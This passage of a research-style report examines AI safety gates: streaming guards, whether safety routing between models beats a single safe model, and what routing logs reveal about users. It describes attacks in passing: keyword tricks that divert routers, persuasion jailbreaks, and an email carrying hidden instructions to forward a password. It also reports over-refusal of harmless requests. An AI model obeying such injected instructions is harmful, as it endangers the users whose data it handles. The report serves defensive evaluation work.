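Checking a streamed answer in batches suits generative guards better than encoders. An encoder reads in both directions, which makes it attractive for checking prompts, but new text can change how it interprets everything before, so it has to start again with every batch. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens and ten batches of 50, it would process 42,750 tokens, compared with 4,500 in a single check at the end. A generative guard reads from left to right, so it can cache its earlier work and process only the new tokens. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this kind of caching to check answers as Claude writes them.

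Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If a probe scores every token of a 500-token answer, a single stray high score among the 500 would be enough to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the average score over 16 consecutive tokens, and in production they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. The probe then stops an answer only if the scores stay high, so a few more tokens of a harmful answer may appear first.

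## Whether safety routing reduces harm more than choosing one good model

A gate that changes which model answers adds delay and false alarms, so it is worth adding only if it prevents harm that a simpler arrangement would not. The simplest arrangement is to send every request to the safest model the operator can afford. The argument for routing is that models fail on different requests, so a router that could predict each model's failures could avoid them.

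Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 dangerous requests and model B to 12, and both fail on only 3. An operator who always uses A gets 10 harmful answers. A perfect chooser, which knows in advance how each model would respond, gets 3. In general, let hᵢ(x) be 1 if model i answers request x harmfully and 0 if it doesn't. With E as the average over requests, the most that routing can gain is

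minᵢ E[hᵢ(x)] − E[minᵢ hᵢ(x)]

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests to compare the best single model with a perfect chooser, which picks the safest model for each request. For pairs of models drawn at random, the better model answered 21.6% of requests harmfully on average, and a perfect chooser would have cut that to 15.7%. With all 44 models available, the best single model answered 3.3% harmfully, and a perfect chooser would have cut that to zero.

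Part of this gap is luck. If two identical models each fail at random on 20% of requests, a perfect chooser fails on 4%, but no router could do better than 20%. Real models' answers also vary between runs, and in one set of repeated runs described in the LessWrong post *the name is not the model*, 36 of 100 decisions flipped. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. It found 6 to 60 times as many requests with at least one harmful answer as when it drew one answer per request. The extra samples also reversed the safety ranking of two models.

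Some of the differences between models are real, though. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and attack methods, the pairing of model and attack explained 18.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 6.5% expected by chance. On SORRY-Bench, another benchmark, however, Bhatti and Vaddina attribute 84% of the apparent effect to noise.

### Routers that send harmful requests to the weaker model

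A router that ignores safety can do worse than a single model. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three routers from RouteLLM, which choose between a strong and a weak model, and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock:

| Router | Simple coding questions sent to the stronger model | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
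| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 92% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 69% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 10% |

The RouteLLM routers seemed to route requests more by category than by difficulty. They sent nearly all coding questions to the strong model, even those the weak model could answer equally well. Adding mathematical or coding keywords to requests from other categories changed the route 98% of the time.

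The weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request. The strong model, GPT-4o, complied with none that came without an attack technique, but with 60% of those that used persuasion techniques. At these rates, using the matrix factorisation router would lead to harmful answers to about 96% of harmful requests without an attack technique, compared with 50% if the model were chosen by coin toss and none if GPT-4o answered them all.

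The test used only 50 harmful requests and an unusually compliant weak model. Kassem and colleagues report no rate of harmful answers for the Bedrock routers. They suspect an imbalance in RouteLLM's training data but did not confirm it. None of the three RouteLLM routers was trained to avoid harm, so the results can't show how a router trained for that purpose would perform.

### Training a router to avoid harm

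Bhatti and Vaddina built such a router. For each model i, a simple classifier reads the words of the request and estimates pᵢ(x), the probability that the model will answer harmfully. The router sends the request to the model with the lowest score,

sᵢ(x) = λpᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)p̄ᵢ

where p̄ᵢ is the model's average estimated harm over all requests. With λ = 1, the router relies entirely on the individual request. With λ = 0, every request gets the same scores, so one model answers everything. The researchers let the training data determine λ.

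The 393 requests fall into seven categories. Two language models had judged every answer, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either model had labeled it harmful. They trained the router on some categories and tested it on others, rotating until every category had been tested. This simulates an operator facing a kind of attack that was missing from the training data.

### A fair model to compare with

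Whether a router looks useful depends on how researchers choose the single model they compare it with. Some compare it with whichever model did best on the test. An operator can't choose a model this way, because they have to pick one before seeing the test results.

Choosing the single model with hindsight gives it two advantages over the router, which has to choose before the results are known. First, the chosen model may simply have been lucky. If ten equally safe models each have a 10% chance of failing on each of 100 requests, the luckiest will fail on fewer than six on average. Second, the choice can take into account how the models handled the new categories. A model that was safest on requests about weapons may not be safest on requests about harassment, and that can be learned only from the test answers.

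Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, had already identified the problem in measurements of accuracy. Bhatti and Vaddina measured its effect on harm. In the table, each number is the share of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Models available | Single model picked from the test answers | Single model picked beforehand | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 |
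| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.082 |

The router does more harm in every row than the model picked from the test answers. It could not have done less in the last row, because in each test at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers. The router does reduce harm in every row compared with the model picked beforehand, by 0.007 with two models and by 0.031 with all 44, or about 7 and 31 fewer harmful answers per thousand harmful requests.

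The hindsight comparison isn't always misleading. Bhatti and Vaddina checked LLMRouterBench, a large router benchmark that uses this comparison, and found that doing so made no difference with the full set of 20 models.

### How often the router changed models

Routing contributed almost nothing to even the small gains in the table. With three, five or 44 models, the training data gave λ = 0 in every test, so the router sent all requests to one model. With two models, it used both in only 0.5% of the draws.

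With all 44 models, the router chose the same single model as the ordinary method in three of the five tests and a safer one in the other two. The gain of 0.031 therefore comes from choosing one model better, by average predicted harm instead of observed harm. The gain also depends on the judge, falling to 0.010 under the Llama judge alone and to zero under the GPT judge alone. With two models, the gain is more stable, at 0.006 to 0.009 under either judge.

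The router stopped choosing a model for each request because it could not predict failures well enough. On new categories, its AUC for telling failures from safe answers was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Bhatti and Vaddina estimate that a router with λ = 1 needs an AUC of about 0.79 to beat the model picked beforehand when choosing between two models, and 0.68 when choosing among 44. The largest text encoder they tried, with eight billion parameters, reached 0.69, but they did not build a router with it.

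Routers that aim for correct answers have similar trouble. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks, where a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points. The best router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 21 routing methods had similar accuracy, far below that of a perfect router, and suggests that routers may need access to part of a model's attempt to do much better.

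Sending every query to one model is safe only if that model is the right one. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), trained routers sent nearly every query to the smallest model. This produced correct answers to 39.2% of medical exam questions, while perfect routing could have reached about 83%.

### When test requests resemble the training data

The same router did much better when Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and test data. Its AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.86, and it used more than one model in at least 59% of the draws. It beat even the single model chosen using the test answers by 0.015 to 0.036, depending on the number of models.

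The random split is a reasonable guide for an operator with steady traffic who retrains the router often. The split by category is a better guide to new attacks, which are a large part of the reason for having a gate. Most operators probably face both familiar and new harmful requests, and neither result shows in what proportion.

The large difference between the two splits may also be specific to the main dataset. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the baseline comparison on six other sets of safety results. For pairs of models facing new groups of requests, picking the single model in hindsight lowered its harm by 0.045 on the main set but by less than 0.01 on each of the others. Much of the effect on the main set came from the copyright category, which supplied 100 of the 393 requests. Without that category, the difference between the two splits fell from 0.041 to 0.011.

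This makes the size of the unfair advantage uncertain, but it doesn't justify routing. To do better, the router would need better predictions on new requests, and correcting the baseline doesn't improve those predictions.

### When the danger arrives after the model is chosen

An agent may receive an innocent request and encounter an attack later. For example, a user may ask for a summary of the day's email, and one of the emails may contain instructions to forward a password. The router can't base its choice of model on that email because it chooses before the agent opens it.

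Bhatti and Vaddina used AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions for agents, to estimate the most that a router could reduce harm. They assumed a router that knew in advance how every model's complete run would end, which no real router could know. Even that router reduced harm by at most 1.8 percentage points compared with a single model picked beforehand.

The bound is low partly because one model already had harm of only 0.002. Routing might help more in a pool of models with different weaknesses. After Bhatti and Vaddina removed the safest models, a router had 0.029 less harm than the single model, but its completion rate on users' tasks was 6.5 percentage points lower. They do not count this as evidence for routing because they had used the test results to decide which models to remove.

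Choosing a good model still matters a great deal for agents. Hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases without a defence and 6.8% with the strongest defence in the data. The safest model had a success rate of 0.2% for a similar set of attacks. The large gains came from picking a resistant model or adding a defence, and an operator can do either once for all traffic.

The bound also leaves out systems that change models partway through a task, as Claude can when a classifier flags a file or search result. To test these systems, researchers would have to stop an agent mid-run and continue with another model. Splicing together two finished runs doesn't work, because the second model may take different steps after the switch.

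Another approach is to restrict what the agent may do, whichever model it uses. In *ROPE* (2026), a language model called a router reads the user's request and adjusts the rules on where the values in the agent's actions may come from. A weak router could loosen a rule by mistake and admit a value that an attacker supplied. When routers could only tighten the default rules, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers tested, although the attacks were not tailored to the defence. Tighter rules can also stop the agent from finishing legitimate work.

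### The price of the safest model

Sending every request to the safest model can lead to more refusals of harmless requests, which a count of harmful answers does not include. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, and only seven models refused more.

In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 1% are unsafe. A model picked at random from the 44 models would answer about 34% of the unsafe requests harmfully, and the safest model about 3%, so using the safest would prevent roughly 300 harmful answers. If the median model refuses 5% of harmless requests, the safest refuses 8.1%, or about 3,070 more harmless requests than the median model.

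This suggests a better use for a router than the one Bhatti and Vaddina tested on chat requests, all of which were harmful. A router could send only suspicious requests to the strict model and the rest to a more permissive one. With the detector from the earlier examples (90% recall and 95% specificity), the operator would still prevent about 270 of the 300 harms. If the harmless requests it flags are typical, only about 150 more people would get an unnecessary refusal.

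That figure is optimistic, because the wording that sets off a detector may also make a strict model refuse. In the worst case, nearly all of the 3,070 extra refusals would fall on the 4,950 harmless requests that the detector flags. The benefit therefore depends on whether the detector and the strict model make mistakes on the same requests, which *False Floors* does not measure.

It can also be hard to tell which model is safest. The two judges named different models as the safest, and their lists of the five safest had only three in common. Their top fives for refusals of harmless requests shared only one model.

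### Favourable results from other kinds of routing

Several papers from 2026 report that routing improves safety, but their systems don't choose among separate models to answer the request. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) routes requests among experts, which are specialised parts of a single model, including some trained on harmful material. The combined system gave safer and more informative answers than the Mistral model it was built on. *HiRoute* (2026) gives one model different learned instructions depending on the kind of hazard. In its sample comparisons, a general safety instruction tended to produce a stock refusal, while HiRoute's answers also offered practical advice on staying safe.

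A router can also act on a draft answer. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) trains one to identify the harm in the draft and pick a matching correction. A version with two billion parameters identified harm about as well as, or better than, a general model six times its size. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) gives SafeRoute as its example of safety-aware routing, but SafeRoute chooses only between guard models.

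These systems do an easier task than the router in *False Floors*. They must recognise what kind of hazard a text contains or how hard the text is to check, but they don't have to predict which of several models will fail on it. Their results support using hazard categories to decide how to handle a request, but are weaker evidence for sending different hazards to different models. A comparison with an untreated base model also doesn't show that the routing itself caused the gain. That would require a comparison with a single model that had the same extra training.

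*False Floors* tests the choice among models, so its result is not evidence that blocking a request or redacting personal data fails. It also counts harmful answers without measuring how much they would help an attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic switch some flagged requests to a less capable model to limit that help, and the switch could reduce the danger even if both models complied equally often.

### A test that could settle the question

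A decisive test would run the same requests through three systems: one good model alone, the same model behind a gate that can block, and a router that can switch models. It would include harmless requests to measure unnecessary refusals, and compare harm at the same rate of those refusals, because any system can reduce harm by refusing more.

Bhatti and Vaddina propose rules for comparing safety routing fairly with a single model. Researchers would declare in advance which groups of requests they are holding out, and choose the single model using only the training data. They would separately report which model turned out to be best in hindsight, and publish the result for every request so that others could recalculate the comparison. Bhatti and Vaddina looked for an evaluation of safety routing that had published such results and found none. For agents, the test would also need models with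 different weaknesses and the ability to switch between them partway through a task.

Detecting a gain like the one with two models would take many more than 393 requests. Suppose the router changes the outcome of 3% of harmful requests, for better or worse, and the net gain is 0.007. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 7.85 × 0.03 / 0.007², or 4,800 harmful requests. They would need more if requests in the same category tend to succeed or fail together. They should also sample several answers to each request so that they don't mistake chance variation for a difference between models.

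Outsiders would struggle to run this test on a commercial service. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined public documentation from 13 providers and found none that let a reader fully match a published safety evaluation to the system users reach, including its routing rules and updates. An operator can record the model versions, thresholds and rules in its own router, but it depends on other companies to disclose changes to the models they host.

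## What the routing decision itself reveals about users

An operator who records every routing decision so that others can check it also collects information about users. A router chooses a model based on a request's content, so the model's name is a clue to that content, even if nobody stored the text. PAPILLON and PRISM limit what a remote model receives, and PPRoute hides the request from the router, but none of them hides the choice of model from people who read the logs or the bill.

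Kassem and colleagues found that routers sort requests largely by category. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) later measured what an observer could learn from that sorting.

### What gateways record without the text

Chen surveyed the documentation and source code of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six (OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS) can keep a record that links each request's model to its caller without keeping the text. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, do this by default. According to *Getting Started with UI Logs*, LiteLLM records the cost, token count and identity for each request, but does not store prompts unless the operator turns this on. AWS's audit log keeps the caller and requested model of ordinary Bedrock calls for 90 days. This log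 reveals a routing decision only if the customer's own application chose between the models.

Many people may be able to read routing records. A gateway administrator can see the sequence of models each person used. In an OpenRouter organisation, every member can see the model, cost and time of every other member's requests. Finance staff may see totals by model. Even an outsider with no logs can infer the topics of prompts from the size and timing of encrypted packets, as McDonald and Bar Or showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) in tests on 28 models.

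An administrator could turn on text logging, but that may break company policy, and according to LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings*, only logs created while the setting is on contain the prompt text. Records of earlier routing decisions, however, already exist. Finance staff, outside monitoring companies and anyone who steals or subpoenas the records can't turn on text logging. Chen's main concern is an employer who tries to work out which employees often ask about health or self-harm, while the employees believe they are safe because text logging is off.

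### Why Chen compared requests of equal length

Chen ran 1.7 million real requests from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M through two cost routers. One was RouteLLM's BERT router, and the other was notdiamond-0001, an older open model from the company Not Diamond. Each router's threshold sent half of the non-sensitive requests to the strong model.

Sensitive requests differ from others in length, and many logs include token counts. An observer can therefore learn something from length alone, and the study had to isolate what the route adds. Chen divided the requests into ten length bands and calculated

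gap = p − Σₖ wₖqₖ

where p is the share of a sensitive category that reaches the strong model, wₖ is the share of that category in length band k, and qₖ is the share of non-sensitive requests in that band that reach the strong model.

Comparing overall routing rates can hide a difference in how a router treats medical and non-sensitive requests if the two groups differ in length. Suppose a router sends 70% of long non-sensitive requests and 30% of short ones to the strong model. If a quarter of non-sensitive requests are long, 40% of non-sensitive requests reach the strong model overall. If 40% of medical requests also reach it, there seems to be no difference. But if three-quarters of the medical requests are long, 60% of non-sensitive requests with the same mix of lengths would have reached the strong model, so the gap for medical requests is −20 percentage points.

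### What one decision reveals

These are the main gaps, in percentage points. A negative number means that the category reached the strong model less often than comparable requests.

| Category | RouteLLM, all requests | RouteLLM, without repeated prompts | notdiamond-0001, all requests | Status of the first RouteLLM figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −19 | −28 | Planned main result |
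| Self-harm | −24 | −19 | −10 | Planned main result |
| Medical | −33 | −31 | −15 | Planned, but exploratory because the labels failed a check |
| Sexual | +10 | – | −5 | Planned secondary result |
| Violence | +7 | – | −5 | Planned secondary result |

Chen set the main tests and their pass marks before obtaining the data or, with reused data, before starting the new analysis. The dates come from Chen's private repository, so outsiders can't verify them. The figures without repeated prompts were added later. People often paste the same prompts into public chatbots, and 61% of the harassment requests in the final test repeated a prompt from Chen's exploratory data. For harassment and self-harm, the third column therefore counts only prompts absent from the exploratory data, and for medical requests it counts each distinct prompt once. Both 19-point gaps still passed the original test, which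 required at least 10 points.

The medical figures are less certain because language models labelled the requests. Chen required 85% of the medical labels to be correct, but on one collection only 75% matched Chen's own labels, and on the other 70% matched labels Claude assigned. OpenAI's moderation system assigned the harassment, self-harm, sexual and violence labels, and Chen did not check them.

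The direction of the gap depends on the router as well as the subject. RouteLLM sent sexual requests to the strong model more often than comparable requests, and notdiamond-0001 sent them less often. An observer therefore needs to know how a particular router behaves before inferring anything about a user's request from its choices.

A single routing decision reveals little about a request. Medical requests made up about 3.3% of the WildChat requests, and RouteLLM sent 81% of them to the weak model, compared with half of the non-sensitive requests. Knowing that a request went to the weak model raises the probability that it was medical from 3.3% to only about 5.2%. For harassment, the route adds almost no information beyond the token count, because length alone separates those requests fairly well.

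Routing for better answers doesn't explain most of the gaps between topics. On RouterBench, which records how well each model answered each question, the two routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the weak model 13 to 42 percentage points more often than other questions. A perfect router, which Chen added afterwards, had gaps of only 1 to 11 points. RouteLLM was 1.3 points less accurate than random routing with the same share of strong-model calls, so in that test it gave up some privacy without improving accuracy.

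### What twenty decisions reveal

A single routing decision reveals little about a user, but a log that links many decisions to one person reveals more. Among WildChat users with at least ten requests, Chen compared frequent medical askers, defined as those with at least 20% medical requests, with users who made no medical requests. A simulated observer counted how many of each user's first 20 requests RouteLLM had sent to the strong model.

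The AUC was 0.71, meaning a randomly chosen frequent medical asker looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen comparison user 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This missed the planned target of 0.75, so the main per-user test failed. The figure is exploratory regardless, because of the medical labels. Message length alone gave an AUC of 0.54.

If the observer's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, 0.71 means that an employer willing to flag 10% of the comparison group would catch about 30% of the frequent askers. In Chen's test group, the employer would flag about 55 of 179 frequent askers and 290 of the 2,935 other users, so about five in six of the people flagged would have asked no medical questions.

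The vLLM router's subject classifier, which labels requests as "health" or another subject, had an AUC of 0.92. At the same 10% error rate, the employer would identify about three-quarters of the frequent askers. Chen treats 0.92 as an upper estimate because the classifier's labels had helped select which messages the language models checked for medical content. The classifier also labelled about a quarter of the sexual and harassing messages in LMSYS as health, so an employer who trusted the label would draw some wrong conclusions.

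More records helped the observer only slowly. With RouteLLM, the observer's AUC rose from 0.68 after five requests to 0.74 after 50. It would have reached about 0.90 after 50 if users had differed only in how often they asked about medicine. But some people who ask no medical questions also write in a way that sends most of their requests to the weak model.

Hiding the individual records would not help much either. In a second split of the users, the count of strong-model answers gave an AUC of 0.72, and the full list of decisions and token counts gave 0.74. A monthly bill showing how many of each person's requests went to each model would contain most of the same information.

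### Defences that equalise the routes

Chen tested several ways to change the router's choices before anyone records them. The table shows results for RouteLLM and medical requests, with AUCs after 20 requests. The last column is the router's own estimate of how much of the benefit of routing each change keeps, where 1 is the undefended router and 0 is random routing. That column is only a rough guide, since RouteLLM's estimates did not match real accuracy on RouterBench.

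| Defence | Gap in points | AUC from the count | AUC from the full log | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −33 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Replace half of the choices with coin tosses | −16 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Equal rates per category, accurate labels | 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Equal rates per category, cheap classifier | −15 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Same model for a whole conversation | −32 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
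| Per-user budget, within one request of half | −9 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Exactly half for each user | −5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Equalising routing rates across categories worked best for single requests. If the router sends 60% of all requests in a length band to the strong model, this defence sends 60% of the medical requests in that band and 60% of the others, choosing those with the highest router scores in each group. On RouterBench, this changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points and cut model costs by 2% to 4%, although gaps of up to 6 points remained. Chen calculated these costs after seeing the planned results.

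The defence depends on accurate labels, and a lightweight classifier removed only about half of the gap. Chen's main planned defence combined this classifier with a per-user budget and failed all four of its tests. Even with accurate labels, the per-user AUC fell only to 0.60. Users who often ask medical questions may also write their other requests differently, or the labels may have missed some of their medical requests.

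Treating all sensitive categories as one group failed because their gaps differ. On RouterBench, pooling them changed RouteLLM's medical gap from −24 to +14 points and left its psychology gap at −14. On LMSYS, sexual requests partly cancelled out harassing ones in the group total, so the self-harm gap moved only from −24 to −22. Pooling did work for notdiamond-0001 on LMSYS, where all the gaps had the same direction.

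The per-user budget also leaks information about users, though less obviously. It lets the router choose freely until a user has received too many or too few strong-model answers, then overrides it. After 20 requests, 60.5% of users who often made medical requests were at the lower limit, compared with 34.4% of users who made none. An observer who knows the limits can use a user's position between them as a clue to whether that user makes medical requests.

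Giving every user strong-model answers to exactly half their requests hides how many the router would otherwise have given, but only after an even number of requests. The router chooses freely for the first request in each pair and must make the opposite choice for the second. If it would otherwise have chosen weak, weak, strong, weak, the log contains weak, strong, strong, weak. An observer who ignores every second entry sees only the router's free choices. When Chen ignored those entries, the AUC after 20 requests rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

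### A safety gate's records are more direct

Chen studied routers that choose by cost or subject, so the implications for safety gates are inferred. An observer of RouteLLM has to guess the subject from a pattern of strong and weak models, but anyone who sees "self-harm" next to an employee's name in a gate's log knows it immediately. A "kept local" entry is almost as clear when the operator keeps only sensitive requests on its own machines. Chen also notes that when a route depends on sensitivity, the record contains the sensitivity label.

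Existing products can store this kind of record. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* lists the name, response and status of each check, and counts of masked personal data, in the same record as the user's ID, email address and team. vLLM Semantic Router's *Distributed Tracing with OpenTelemetry*, written for version 0.1, describes traces that include the user's ID, the types of personal data found, whether the router detected a jailbreak, and what it did. According to *VSR Decision Tracking Headers*, the same router also writes the subject category into a header on successful answers, so any system that stores headers may store the category too.

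Sometimes the name of the model that answered is enough to reveal why a request was flagged. For example, a bill showing that Opus 4.8 answered a request sent to Claude Fable 5.1 suggests that the cybersecurity classifier flagged the request, because flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

Equalising rates can't solve this problem, because a safety gate protects people only if it sends self-harm requests to the careful model more often than other requests. A cost router, by contrast, doesn't need to treat medical requests differently as a group. The defence also requires a sensitive label for every request, which would create a new privacy risk if the operator stored those labels.

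Many of the labels in a gate's log would also be wrong. In the earlier example with 1% unsafe requests, about 85% of the alarms were false. That detector wrongly flagged 5% of safe requests. If its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 99% chance of at least one false entry. An employer who searched the log for "self-harm" would find entries for nearly every heavy user.

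### Why operators still need the records

The bank example showed that audits and appeals depend on these records. vLLM makes a similar case for version 0.3 of its router and adds that operators must be able to find out which policy version was active.

vLLM (2026) introduced a feature for this in January called Router Replay. It leaves out the text of requests and answers by default but keeps the rule, the subject category and the signals that matched. vLLM recommends the same setting for sensitive data. This protects the details of a request, but not the fact that a rule named "self-harm" applied to it. It also makes appeals harder, since a reviewer can see that the rule fired but not whether it should have. For the person concerned, the log then contains the accusation without the evidence that could disprove it.

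Operators can reduce the conflict by limiting how long they keep records, who can read them and how much detail they contain.

Deleting records limits what a later breach or subpoena can expose. An operator that accepts appeals for 30 days could delete most verdicts soon after that. Many systems don't delete records by default. LiteLLM's *Maximum Retention Period for Spend Logs* warns that with no limit set, "nothing is ever deleted". Operators can limit logs by age or size, but the size limit doesn't apply to the table that lists which checks ran on each request, so an operator who sets only a size limit keeps those rows indefinitely. OpenRouter does not accept requests to delete activity logs, citing operational and compliance needs. Short retention does little to limit what a current administrator can learn, since in Chen's test five RouteLLM decisions revealed almost as much as 20.

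Restricting access addresses that problem more directly. The operator could store verdicts under random identifiers and let only the appeals team look up the names. Administrators who fix routing errors rarely need to know who sent a request. In LiteLLM, an operator can leave check results out of the stored log, but other connected logging systems still receive them, so each needs its own restriction.

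Two cases from 2026 show how access controls can fail. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a bug that could copy users' login credentials into the logs if an operator's custom check returned the whole request. Anyone with access to those logs or to the connected monitoring system could read the credentials. vLLM Semantic Router's *security* (2026) reports that, as of July, Router Replay had no access check of its own, so operators had to put one in front of it.

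Aggregated data can support statistics but not appeals, which require a record of the individual request. OpenRouter categorizes a small sample of prompts and stores the results without linking them to an account, unless the customer has agreed to share prompts. A safety team could use similar totals to see whether self-harm alerts are rising. The totals have to cover many people, because Chen's results show that one person's total still reveals a lot, and a count of one alert in a team of three is hardly anonymous. Sampling also limits appeals. If the operator keeps traces for 10% of requests, nine out of ten appeals will have no trace to examine.

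An operator could also give the record to the user. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* describes an optional field that shows the caller what the router did with a request. A gate could digitally sign such a record and delete its own copy, and a user who wanted to appeal would send the record back. Auditors would still need another source, because most users who receive a wrong answer never appeal, and those whose dangerous requests got through have no reason to.

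### What nobody has measured

No study in this literature has measured what an insider can learn from the logs of a working safety gate. Chen's per-user results cover only medical requests, because LMSYS, the source of the self-harm and harassment requests, has no user identifiers. They also cover only English conversations, and WildChat identifies users by IP address, which can count several people as one user or one person as two. A planned test of OpenRouter's commercial router was still pending in October.

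To measure what a gate's log reveals about users, researchers would need traffic linked to users and human-checked labels. They could then count how many users the log marks correctly and wrongly, and repeat the count under different limits on retention, access and detail. They would also need to record how many appeals and audits each limit makes impossible. An operator needs both figures to tell how much accountability it gives up for a given amount of privacy.
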